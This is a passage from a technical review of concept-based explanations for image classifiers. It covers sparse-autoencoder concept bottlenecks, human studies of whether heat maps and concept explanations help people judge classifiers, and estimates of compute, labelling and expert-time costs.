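The method assumes that CLIP represents a combination of concepts as a sum. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues put two pictures on one canvas and approximated the combined image's encoding with a weighted sum of the two pictures' separate encodings. For ImageNet pictures, the mean weights were 0.48 and 0.45, close to the 0.5 each would have in a simple average, and the weighted sum had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the combined image's encoding. The assumption is roughly right, at least for pictures placed side by side.

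When Bhalla and colleagues replaced CLIP's encodings with the reconstructions, classification remained fairly accurate, but the reconstructions were often no closer to the originals than those built from random atoms. They suggest that the missing part is mostly meaningless noise. Some of it does have meaning, though, because adding ImageNet's class names to the dictionary considerably improved accuracy on ImageNet, where many classes are species that two common words can't describe.

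Removing the dictionary words for glasses from photographs of celebrities lowered accuracy at recognising glasses from 0.88 to 0.69, while accuracy for gender fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. Because the classifier used only the reconstruction, no error term could carry the removed information about glasses, though related words in the dictionary could still carry some of it.

### Discovering concepts before naming them

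Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, learn the dictionary and use text only to label it. They train a sparse autoencoder with an L1 penalty on CLIP's encodings of a large, general image collection. They name each latent after the word whose CLIP encoding is closest to the latent's dictionary atom, choosing from the 20,000 most common English words. They then freeze the encoder, use the latents as a bottleneck and train a sparse linear head for each new task.

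With CLIP's ResNet-50, the bottleneck reached 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for a linear classifier on the original encodings and 67.5% for a label-free bottleneck. This accuracy is little evidence that the latents' names are right, because the autoencoder has 8,192 latents for an encoding with only 1,024 entries, and even random directions can preserve accuracy when there are so many.

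A better test used a dataset with land birds on land and water birds on water in the training images, but mixed backgrounds in the test images. Rao and colleagues limited the head to five concepts per class and sorted them by name into bird concepts, such as "sparrow" and "gull", and others, such as "forest" and "beach". Keeping only the bird concepts raised accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%, and removing them lowered it to 60.8%. For water birds on land, keeping only the bird concepts raised accuracy from 57.5% to 71.3%. So the ten concept names were informative enough to guide a correction.

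The names are less reliable across the whole dictionary, because every atom has a closest word, even if it represents nothing recognisable. In a survey with 22 respondents, the latents were more consistent and better named than CLIP's original neurons, but those whose atoms matched their names poorly were often unclear. The names also depend on the vocabulary. One latent for Christmas trees and another for trees in fields both got the name "tree". Removing "bridge" from the vocabulary changed the names of two bridge latents to "Prague" and "Lisbon".

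Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, reproduced the main ideas, but to a lesser extent than the original paper reported. Many active latents did not seem to match their names. This could happen because the method names a latent by its atom, while the encoder determines when the latent is active, and the two may not agree. A revised method of aligning latents with names produced concepts that were more interpretable in a user study, but it slightly lowered accuracy.

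Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, use the discovered latents only as suggestions. A language model that accepts images describes the pictures that activate each latent most, proposes concepts and scores their suitability for the task. The method then selects phrases whose CLIP encodings best rebuild the images, and represents each image as a sparse sum of those encodings, as SpLiCE does. If $c_j$ is the encoding of phrase $j$, $\beta_j$ its weight in the image and $w_c$ the head's weights for class $c$, the logit is

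$$S_c = \sum_j \beta_j\,(w_c \cdot c_j) + b_c.$$

This is the same product as in the reeds example, but without an error term, because the head never receives the error. The explanation therefore covers the entire logit, but that logit belongs to a different classifier. If the phrases omitted manes, the explanation would still be complete, but the classifier could no longer use manes.

Average accuracy on 11 datasets was 86.97%, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier on CLIP's original encodings, so very little useful information was lost.

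### Treating a name as a hypothesis

Mechanistic CBM, the method introduced in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, works with any trained backbone and does not use the latents as the bottleneck. Its reason is that a latent's name is only a guess at what the latent represents. The method uses the latents to find candidate concepts, then trains new concept scores to match the names:

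1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the backbone's activations and discard latents that are almost never active.
2. Show a language model ten images that activate a latent, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't. Ask it for a name, then merge near-identical names.
3. Have the model label about 1,000 images per concept as showing the concept or not. Half are images that activate the latent strongly, and half are images that don't activate it.
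4. Train a concept layer on these labels, then freeze it and train a sparse linear head.

To compare bottlenecks fairly, the paper measures the number of contributing concepts (NCC). For each image and class, it multiplies every concept score by its head weight, ignores the sign, and counts how many of the largest products are needed to reach 95% of the total. NCC is the average count. If four concepts contribute 1.5, 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, the total is 2.5 and the first two make up 96% of it, so the count is 2.

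The older measure, NEC, counts nonzero weights, so it would count all four and penalise classes that vary a lot. A "pineapple" class may need some concepts for peeled fruit and others for fruit in a field, although no single picture needs them all. NCC avoids this problem, but the paper averages it over all classes, so explaining the predicted class may take more concepts than the average.

The table gives accuracy at an NCC of 5. The version of VLG-CBM tested here checks every concept on every image, which removes the leakage from its class-dependent labels.

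| Classifier | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, no bottleneck | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Mechanistic CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, every image checked | 69.1% | 64.6% | too costly |
| Label-free bottleneck | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| Discover-then-Name, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |
| Discover-then-Name, CLIP ResNet-50 | 38.2% | 35.4% | 46.7% |

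Discover-then-Name with ResNet-50 drops from the 72.9% accuracy that Rao and colleagues reported on ImageNet to 46.7%, so much of its accuracy depended on adding up many small contributions. It is at a disadvantage on the birds and skin lesions because it requires CLIP, while the other bottlenecks use a backbone trained for the task.

Mechanistic CBM's concept scores also matched their labels well on new bird images, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.90 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.62 for VLG-CBM. But each method used its own concepts and labelling program, so the figures measure how learnable the labels were, not whether they were correct. Some skin concepts referred to skin tone, probably because the highlighting around a mole misled the language model.

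Replacing the names with random words tests how much the concepts matter. On the birds, real concepts gave higher accuracy than random words at an NCC between 3 and 5, but about the same accuracy at 10 or more. Even at low NCC, random words did far better than chance. Finding the concepts inside the network therefore doesn't prevent leakage, and the explanations are most credible when the head uses only a few concepts.

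### Pruning latents and adding missing concepts

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the autoencoder but change which latents it contains. They steer models that describe or generate images, not classifiers, and score each latent for interpretability and steerability. The interpretability score measures how closely the latent's activity across many images matches CLIP's scores for the best-fitting phrase, which becomes the latent's name. To score steerability, they set the latent to a high value, prompt the model LLaVA to describe a blank white image in one word, and compare the answer with the name.

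Of the 65,536 latents in a CLIP autoencoder, only 19% scored above average on both measures. Using the steerability of CLIP's original neurons as the threshold, instead of the latents' average, raises the share to 29%. The autoencoder also had no latent named after 27% to 45% of the phrases in two ImageNet concept lists. Some of those concepts may still have been represented, because each latent gets only one name and a near-synonym may have fitted slightly better.

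The combined model, CB-SAE, keeps the 30,000 latents with the best total scores and freezes them. It then adds latents for the concepts on the user's list that the kept latents don't cover. It trains the new latents to follow CLIP's scores for their phrases and to recover the reconstruction quality lost in pruning. Training also aims for the encoder to still detect a concept after it has been written into the activation.

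Interpretability rose by an average of 32.1% and steerability by 14.5% across two versions of LLaVA and an image generator. Most of the increase comes from discarding low-scoring latents, which would raise the averages even if nothing else changed. The table gives the scores for one version of LLaVA.

| Latents | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Original autoencoder, all latents | 0.154 | 0.198 |
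| Latents kept after pruning | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Added concept latents | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| CB-SAE, all latents | 0.244 | 0.261 |

The added latents barely change the averages, but they cover concepts the user asked for. Their high interpretability is partly a result of training, because the objective and the evaluation both use CLIP models.

Pruning hard-to-interpret latents also removes useful information. Kulkarni and colleagues' *Appendix* (2026) reports that latents with low scores on both measures mattered about four times as much for reconstruction as those with high scores on both. The combined model largely made up for the loss, reaching 73.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 74.1% for the original autoencoder.

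The two steerability scores had a correlation of only 0.06 across 1,329 concepts that the researchers added for both LLaVA and the image generator. The models used different versions and layers of CLIP, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, a latent that steers LLaVA well may have little effect on an image classifier, and the researchers did not try to steer a classifier.

### Faults that survive the combination

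Combining the methods solves some problems. An autoencoder can suggest concepts that a TCAV user would not have thought to test. If a bottleneck discards the autoencoder's reconstruction error, the classification head cannot use information outside the named concepts. Users can also add a concept that the dictionary missed, if they can name it.

Instability is harder to remove. Retraining an autoencoder can produce different atoms, so a bottleneck built on it may explain the same decision through different concepts. The results for Mechanistic CBM are averages of three runs, but all three runs used the same concept labels, so the results don't measure this variation.

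The combined methods also keep the associations the backbone has learned. In one of Rao and colleagues' examples, the latent named "plane" was active for an image of an airport terminal. With a linear head, a user could correctly calculate how much "plane" added to the logit, but would still have to check whether the image showed a plane.

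## Do these explanations help people judge a classifier?

People can use an explanation to predict what a classifier will do with a new image, spot its mistakes, discover that it relies on something it shouldn't, or make a better decision with the classifier's help. Researchers can score people on each of these tasks because each has a right answer. Asking people whether an explanation looks convincing measures only its plausibility.

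In applied work, the only human evidence for an explanation is often that it looks convincing. In *Beyond Occlusion*, Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) wanted faster heat maps for a network that detects prostate cancer in tissue slides. They chose HiResCAM partly because a pathologist who looked at maps for 87 slides agreed that they picked out known cancer patterns, but the pathologist also noticed many false positives. This may be enough for debugging the network, but nobody measured whether pathologists diagnose more accurately with the maps.

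### Predicting the classifier's output

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online for a stricter test. Participants studied five images, each with a classifier's prediction and a heat map, and then predicted its output for seven new images without heat maps, which could have given the answer away. Participants did this three times. One comparison group saw no maps, and another saw maps of whatever stands out in a picture, made without the classifier.

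Each of the three tasks had about 30 people per method. One network had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. Another sorted leaves into two plant families that people can't separate by shape. The third, a ResNet50, often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the huskies and the foxes, half the predictions were wrong, so being able to tell the animals apart didn't help.

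Fel and colleagues later used the same procedure to test two concept methods, their own matrix factorisation method CRAFT and the older ACE, which finds concepts by clustering pieces of images. The table gives the share of outputs that people predicted correctly, averaged over the three rounds.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map made without the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
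| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad (averaged pixel gradients) | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT, concepts and heat maps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

Explanations helped people most on the husky and wolf images, where heatmaps that highlight the snow more or less reveal the classifier's rule. The gains were smaller on the leaf images, and the gain from Grad-CAM was not statistically significant. On the fox images, people did no better with any of the explanations than without one.

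CRAFT's lead over Grad-CAM on the huskies is large. Its lead over SmoothGrad on the leaves is about one point, and the heat-map scores come from the earlier participants, so I wouldn't draw conclusions from that difference.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps failed on the foxes because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. They measured how alike the highlighted regions looked for the two classes in each task, and the more alike the regions were, the less the maps helped. But they had only three tasks, and many other differences between the tasks could produce the same pattern. CRAFT shows what the evidence is, and it also failed on the foxes. Perhaps the network's mistakes on the foxes follow no rule that a person can learn from 15 pictures.

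The same experiment is evidence against using deletion tests as a substitute for user studies. Heat maps with better deletion scores were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less useful.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 small online studies with 950 people in total. (The lead author is not the Kim of the TCAV paper.) The studies compared Grad-CAM with three classifiers that have built-in explanations. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches and displays it as a heat map, ProtoPNet is the prototype network described earlier, and ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree.

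In one test, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four classes, without the class names, and picked the correct class, so guessing would score 25%. The table gives the results for birds. Its last column covers only images that the model classified correctly.

| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct class picked from four |
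|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

The Grad-CAM judgments are of little use for filtering predictions. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a user keeps only the predictions that seem believable. Of all the model's predictions, the user keeps 0.8 × 0.724 = 0.579 that are right and 0.2 × 0.672 = 0.134 that are wrong. The kept predictions are then right 81% of the time, one percentage point more than before.

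Kim, Meister and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust a model even when it is wrong. Their design can't quite establish this, because no group judged predictions without an explanation, and people may believe a program by default. The results do show that the explanations gave people little reason to doubt the model.

Participants were much better at picking the correct class from four options with Grad-CAM, but only when the model was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 26.4%, about chance. They identified the model's own choice 69.2% of the time when it was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. So they could often tell which class the model favoured, but this doesn't help someone decide whether to overrule it.

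HIVE's scores for prototype networks can be disputed. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the activation values, grouped the prototypes by class and asked for finely graded ratings, so participants did not follow the model's process. HIVE also simplified the ProtoTree task, because people in a pilot study found the full sequence of up to ten decisions overwhelming. Participants were shown the model's earlier decisions and made only the last two themselves. The low score therefore comes from a simplified task, though people might have done no better on the full one. More fundamentally, people and ProtoTree disagreed about what looks similar, and their similarity ratings had a correlation of only 0.06.

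Participants still wanted explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it for a low-risk use, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use.

The closest recent medical study, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026), tested whether a program could use heat maps to detect errors, and involved no human readers. The researchers trained two networks on chest X-rays and checked 303,768 decisions per network, at the original hospital and at two others. For each map, they measured how concentrated the heat was in the relevant part of the chest. Adding this measure to an error detector based on the network's confidence raised the area under its curve by at most 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the convolutional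 network, the relation between concentrated heat and correct answers reversed between hospitals.

Checking whether the heat is in the right place adds almost no information beyond the network's own confidence, though a radiologist might notice something in a map that this measure misses. A search of preprints found no study from 2025 or 2026 that tested whether heat maps alone improve clinicians' decisions. The search did not cover medical journals, which may well contain some.

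### Finding a bias that nobody mentioned

The husky experiment suggests that heat maps are good at exposing biases, but every photograph in it had a background for the map to highlight. A heat map can highlight a hospital tag only if the user opens an X-ray that has one.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a model themselves. Some of the classifiers were sound, and others relied on an irrelevant signal that the researchers had planted in the training images. The researchers warned one group about such signals but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

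| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Biased, no warning | Sound, warning | Biased, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group given both TCAV and a warning rejected the biased classifier, with a median rating of 2. This is the best evidence that TCAV helps people with a practical task, but it is weaker than it seems because TCAV users rated the biased classifier one point below the sound one with or without the warning, and so did SmoothGrad users. Judging by the medians, the warning seems to have made TCAV users stricter with both classifiers without making them better at telling the two apart.

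Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to rely on a hospital tag in X-rays of hands, then computed TCAV scores for ordinary medical concepts. The scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of a network that did not rely on the tag. Only testing the tag itself exposed the problem, so a user would already have to suspect the tag. When they trained a network to rely on a blurred background instead, TCAV struggled to detect this even when they tested for the blur directly. Pixel-level heat maps had the opposite fault as well, often highlighting a tag that the network did not use.

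### Deciding with a bottleneck's help

Koh and colleagues' simulated expert, who corrected concepts without ever making a mistake, greatly improved a bottleneck's accuracy. Real people have been less impressive.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave 12 doctors and trainees with dermatology expertise ten skin images each and a concept bottleneck model that was right on 70% of them. Only seven of the 12 changed any concepts. Another 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a bottleneck model that recognised the cards. Concept explanations made people agree with the model more often, but they did not significantly improve accuracy, and some of the added trust was misplaced. Both groups were small. None of the doctors or trainees worked without the concepts,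 so the skin study can't show what the concepts contributed.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, with 705 participants, in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In one experiment, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, a text task whose bottleneck had the same design as one for images. In the other, 342 people sorted photographs of two similar kinds of sparrow.

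The researchers assigned each person to one of four levels of support: nothing, the model's label, the label with six concepts marked as detected or not, or the same display with concepts the person could switch on and off to update the label. Each person judged ten items without feedback. The model got eight of them right and two wrong.

| Support | Emails, accuracy | Birds, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
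| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and switchable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On the email task, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, and the three did not differ significantly from one another. On the bird task, both concept groups did significantly better than unaided people, while the label-only group did not. But neither concept group did significantly better than the label-only group, so it remains uncertain whether the concepts themselves helped. Someone who copied the model's answers would have scored 80% on both tasks.

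The most encouraging result is that people with concepts correctly classified 68% of the emails that the model got wrong, compared with 55% in the label-only group. Concepts seem to have protected people from the model's mistakes, although people with concepts did no better on these emails than people with no support.

This result did not recur in the bird task. When the model was right, people's accuracy rose from 74% without support to 85% with labels and about 90% with concepts. When the model was wrong, people with switchable concepts scored 60%. The published averages imply roughly 70% for people without support, 55% for those with labels and 50% for those with fixed concepts. None of these differences was statistically significant, and they don't suggest that seeing the concepts helped people resist the model's mistakes.

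### What people did with the switches

Participants mostly used the switches as intended. On the birds, they changed 33% of the concepts that the model had wrong and 5% of those it had right. On the emails, where concepts such as "operational tone" are harder to judge, the figures were 22% and 9%. Changing a concept was associated with higher accuracy on the birds (88% against 79%) but not on the emails (82% against 83%).

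About a third of the people who had switches never touched them. Excluding them raises the switchable group's accuracy on birds to 86%, which is just significantly better than labels alone (p = 0.049). Bogani and colleagues take this as evidence that interaction is what makes bottlenecks useful. They acknowledge that the remaining people may have been more motivated, but doubt that this explains everything, because the same exclusion made no comparable difference with emails. That argument isn't very strong, since extra effort may help more with unfamiliar sparrows than with emails. The exclusion also removes the least engaged people from only one of the two groups being compared.

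A short field guide could also explain the benefit of concepts. Before the bird task, everyone studied three example photographs of each species, but the concept groups also received this guide, which listed clues such as a striped chest for a Savannah sparrow and plain sides for a Le Conte's sparrow. People could have used the guide without paying attention to what the model detected. A group with the guide but no model would have separated the two effects.

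Some of the concept names were also wrong. The concept that participants knew as "crested head" came from a detector trained on labels for a brown crown, and "warm-coloured eyebrow" came from one trained on labels for the nape, the back of the neck. People's improvement despite these errors is easier to explain if much of it came from the field guide.

In both experiments, people shown concepts had about the same overall trust in the model as people shown only labels. People who used the concept switches were slightly less likely than label-only users to agree that the system could outperform a human novice, perhaps because they had seen its errors in more detail. On the bird task, switchable concepts made people more confident in their own answers than no support did.

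### Sparse autoencoders and expert users

I found no study in which people used sparse autoencoder latents to predict an image classifier's output, catch its errors, find a bias or make a better decision. People have judged whether latents look consistent and predicted when one is active, but neither task involves judging the classifier.

The closest study, *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026), covers text rather than images. It presents a tool that ranks latents by how often the classifier is wrong on the texts that activate them. Five PhD students who already knew about sparse autoencoders each spent 30 minutes using it to explore a news classifier. They liked the ranking, but some complained that latents had no clear meaning or did not respond as expected to test sentences. The researchers wanted feedback on the tool, so they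 did not measure whether the students understood the classifier better afterwards.

Most of the evidence for the other methods comes from online workers who spent a few minutes making two-way choices with a handful of concepts. Experts might get more out of the same explanations. When Fel and colleagues asked people to find the odd one out among five image crops, four of which showed the same CRAFT concept, machine-learning experts succeeded 70% of the time and other people 61%. But experts in the subject of the images may have less to gain, because a dermatologist, for example, already knows which features of a mole to check. The sparrow task used six hand-picked concepts and photographs showing all the relevant body parts, which are nearly ideal conditions for a bottleneck. A classifier with hundreds of classes would need far more concepts than people can comfortably read.

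## What each method costs in computing, labels and expert time

Heat maps take computing time for every image, and TCAV needs example pictures for every concept. Concept bottleneck models and sparse autoencoders require most of their work before they explain any images. Which method needs the fewest resources therefore depends on how many images, concepts and classes someone wants to ask about.

In the table, $F$ is a forward pass, one run of the network on one image. $B$ is a backward pass, which computes gradients and takes roughly as long as two forward passes. $K$ is the number of channels, $n$ is the number of images per concept, and $s$ is the number of vectors fitted per concept.

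| Method | Paid once | Each extra image | Each extra concept | Each extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | nothing, if the head is suitable | $F$ | – | nothing |
| Grad-CAM | nothing | $F + B$ | – | $B$ per image |
| Score-CAM | $F$ for a blank image | $(K+1)F$ | – | nothing |
| TCAV | $F$ per random image | $F + B$ | $n$ pictures, $nF$, $s$ fits | $F + B$ for each of its images |
| Bottleneck, labelled by hand | training the network | $F$ | one label per training image, then retraining | labelled training images and new head weights |
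| Sparse autoencoder | $F$ per training image, training the dictionary | $F$ and the encoder | naming a latent, if there is one | nothing, if the head is linear |

### Heat maps

*Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) timed several methods on an NVIDIA 1080 Ti, a graphics card from 2017. Over six sets of images, Grad-CAM took an average of 0.023 seconds per image and Score-CAM took 3.378 seconds. At those speeds, 10,000 images would take about 4 minutes with Grad-CAM and 9.4 hours with Score-CAM.

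Score-CAM is slower than Grad-CAM because it needs many more forward passes. ResNet50, the network used for the main results, ends in 2,048 feature maps, so Score-CAM runs 2,048 masked copies of every image through it. Grad-CAM does about as much work as three forward passes. The measured ratio is 147, lower than the almost 700 that the pass counts imply, probably because a graphics card can process many masked copies at once.

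A second set of timings, from Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026), in *DD-CAM*, covers vision transformers too.

| Seconds per image | *Fusion-CAM* | *DD-CAM*, convolutional networks with linear heads | *DD-CAM*, vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.042 |
| Recipro-CAM | – | 0.015 | 0.070 |
| Group-CAM | 0.479 | – | – |
| Ablation-CAM | – | 1.546 | 6.929 |
| Score-CAM | 3.378 | 1.646 | 4.086 |

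Group-CAM saves time by merging similar channels before it masks the image. Recipro-CAM masks locations in the feature maps instead of the image, so only the last part of the network has to run again. Eshghi and colleagues cite it as 148 times faster than Score-CAM, though the times in the table put it at about 114 times faster. For CLIP, gScoreCAM uses gradients to pick the most promising channels and masks the image with only those, which makes it about eight times faster than Score-CAM.

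RISE is slower still because it runs the classifier on 8,000 masked images per explanation, according to *SESS* (Tursun, Denman and colleagues, 2022). At Score-CAM's speed per masked image, one explanation would take about 13 seconds, and explaining 10,000 images would take about 37 hours.

One advantage of Score-CAM is that it can map additional classes without further passes, because the classifier scores every class for each masked copy of the image. Grad-CAM needs another backward pass for each class.

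Krebs and colleagues switched from occlusion to HiResCAM, which cut the time per tile of a tissue slide from 1.06 to 0.08 seconds and the graphics memory needed from 36 to 1.6 GB. They report that the time for all 87 slides fell from 3.3 days to 2 hours. That is a factor of 40, but the change of method accounts for a factor of only about 13. Their faster implementation of HiResCAM probably explains some of the rest.

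### Concept vectors

TCAV's passes through the network take little computation. The gradient of a class's logit doesn't depend on the concept, so a user can compute it once per image, store it and multiply it by every concept vector. Fitting the vectors takes longer because each concept needs many of them. Kim and colleagues typically fit 500 per concept, and Nicolson and colleagues 30.

FastCAV saves time by subtracting average activations instead of training a linear classifier to find the concept vector. The result has the same direction as a pattern-based vector, but the method doesn't correct for a bad set of example pictures.

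*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) reports computing concept vectors 46.4 times faster on average than the usual classifier, and up to 63.6 times faster. On ordinary processors, one vector at ResNet50's last convolutional layer took 0.3 seconds instead of 13.8. At that rate, 100 concepts with 30 vectors each would take 15 minutes instead of 11.5 hours, and with 500 vectors each, about 4 hours instead of 8 days.

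Both kinds of vector detected their concepts with 98% accuracy at that layer, but FastCAV's were much more stable when the random images changed. Its vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.19 for vectors from the usual classifier.

FastCAV was far faster than the usual classifier in both the paper's main experiment and a smaller rerun, but the times in seconds are less certain than this advantage. Averaged over ResNet50's layers, the usual classifier took 135.4 seconds per vector in the main experiment but only 2.9 seconds in the rerun.

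Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, advise putting all of a fixed supply of random images into one fit if the vector itself has to be stable, for instance to repair a network. For a stable TCAV score, splitting the images into several runs and averaging the scores works better. In their experiments, doubling the number of runs with the same total number of random images took about 1.5 times as long.

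None of this reduces the number of concept pictures needed. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 per concept, twice as many as Kim and colleagues used, so 100 concepts would need at least 6,000 pictures.

### Labels for a bottleneck

The bird dataset has 11,788 photographs, each labeled for 312 attributes, which makes 3,677,856 labels. If a person needed two seconds per label, labeling the whole set would take 2,043 hours, about a working year.

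CLIP can score the same pairs with 12,100 passes, one for each photograph and one for each attribute, because a score is the product of two encodings. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that one version of CLIP uses 8.73 billion arithmetic operations per image. All the photographs would need about 103 trillion operations, which would take about ten seconds on a graphics card that sustains 10 trillion per second. Loading the photographs would probably take longer.

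A language model that accepts images costs more because it has to process the image and the concept together. Mechanistic CBM labels about 1,000 images per concept, so the bird attributes would need about 312,000 labels. At an assumed price of a tenth of a cent each, those labels would cost about $312. Paying people $20 an hour to label every image-attribute pair would cost about $41,000.

Automatic labels save less once someone checks them, and this checking is hard to avoid because the labels' errors are often consistent and accuracy doesn't reveal them.

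### Training and naming a dictionary

The amount of training data for a sparse autoencoder varies widely. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) trained 200 latents on ten ImageNet classes with 1,500 images each. DINOv2 produces 261 tokens per image, so 50 passes over these images used about 200 million activations. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) did the same with all 1.3 million ImageNet training images, using about 17 billion activations.

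Few papers report how long it takes to train a sparse autoencoder. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), training one on a vision model took about 12 hours on two NVIDIA 3090 cards, and evaluating it took 5 minutes. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* used a single, more powerful A100 card and mostly used only the class token, which greatly reduces the amount of data.

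The storage needed for activations depends on which tokens are saved. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) lists 1,281,167 training images and 768 numbers per token for the base version of DINOv2. At two bytes per number, the class tokens take up 2 GB and all 261 tokens take up 514 GB. Recomputing the activations in every training round avoids storing them, but 50 rounds would need 64 million forward passes.

All of this is for one layer. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained 40 autoencoders, one for each layer of a larger DINOv2.

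Applying a trained dictionary can add very little computation. When Chatzoudis and colleagues applied one to CLIP's class token, computation per image rose by about 0.05%, from 8.7295 to 8.7342 billion operations. Their dictionary was small, though, and encoding all 50 of that network's tokens with 49,152 latents would add about 3.8 billion operations, or 43%.

Naming features is harder to scale. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. The transcoders have 589,824 features across the 12 layers of CLIP. At two minutes each, naming them all would take one person almost ten working years. About 5% of the features are active for any given image, but naming those roughly 29,000 features would still take nearly 1,000 hours. In practice, people name only the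 features that contribute most.

A language model can draft names for sparse autoencoder latents. Mechanistic CBM shows the model 20 images per latent, so 8,192 latents require about 164,000 images. Assuming one cent per latent, drafting the names costs $82, and checking them becomes the main expense.

### One budget for 10,000 images and 100 concepts

Suppose a team has a trained ResNet50, 10,000 images in ten equal classes, and wants explanations in terms of about 100 concepts. The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

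- Every pass takes 0.023 seconds, Grad-CAM's measured time, with or without a gradient. This overstates the cost of plain forward passes.
- A person needs 5 seconds to look at a heat map, 10 seconds to find and check a concept picture, 2 seconds to give or check a label, 1 minute to vet a phrase and 2 minutes to inspect a latent.
- TCAV uses 60 pictures per concept and 30 random sets of 60. It works one block before the last, because at the last block its scores could only be 0 or 1. The activations there are twice as long, so each fit should take about twice as long, or 27.6 seconds with the usual classifier and 0.6 with FastCAV.
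- The hand-labelled bottleneck retrains the whole network for 50 rounds. The CLIP-labelled one freezes it and trains only a concept layer and a head. A person vets the 100 phrases and checks 50 labels for each.
- The sparse autoencoder has 8,192 latents and trains on the 49 locations of each image for 50 rounds. At 5 trillion operations per second, one run takes 16 minutes, and the team tries ten settings. One latent in three gets a usable name, so a person inspects 300 latents and then checks 100 names on 50 images each.

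| Method | Computing | Labels or pictures | Expert time | Retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 4 minutes | none | 14 hours | none |
| Score-CAM | 9.4 hours | none | 14 hours | none |
| TCAV, usual classifier | 23 hours | 6,000 pictures | 17 hours | none |
| TCAV, FastCAV | 37 minutes | 6,000 pictures | 17 hours | none |
| Bottleneck, labelled by hand | 3.2 hours | 1,000,000 labels | 556 hours | whole network |
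| Bottleneck, labelled by CLIP | about 10 minutes | 5,000 checked labels | 4.4 hours | new concept layer and head |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.8 hours | 5,000 checked labels | 13 hours | none |

People's time exceeds computing time in every row except TCAV with the usual classifier. Most teams would therefore save more time by choosing better what to look at than by using faster software. A team that looked at 500 heat maps instead of 10,000 would need 42 minutes. The time for the hand-labelled bottleneck would rise to 2,778 hours if a dermatologist took ten seconds per label.

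The CLIP-labelled bottleneck needs the least expert time, but it replaces the classifier with one that may be less accurate. The estimate for the sparse autoencoder is the least certain. Its dictionary may miss rare concepts if it learns from only 10,000 images, and if only one latent in ten had a usable name, inspecting the latents would take 33 hours instead of 10. The heat maps give no information about the 100 concepts.

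### Which costs fall with use

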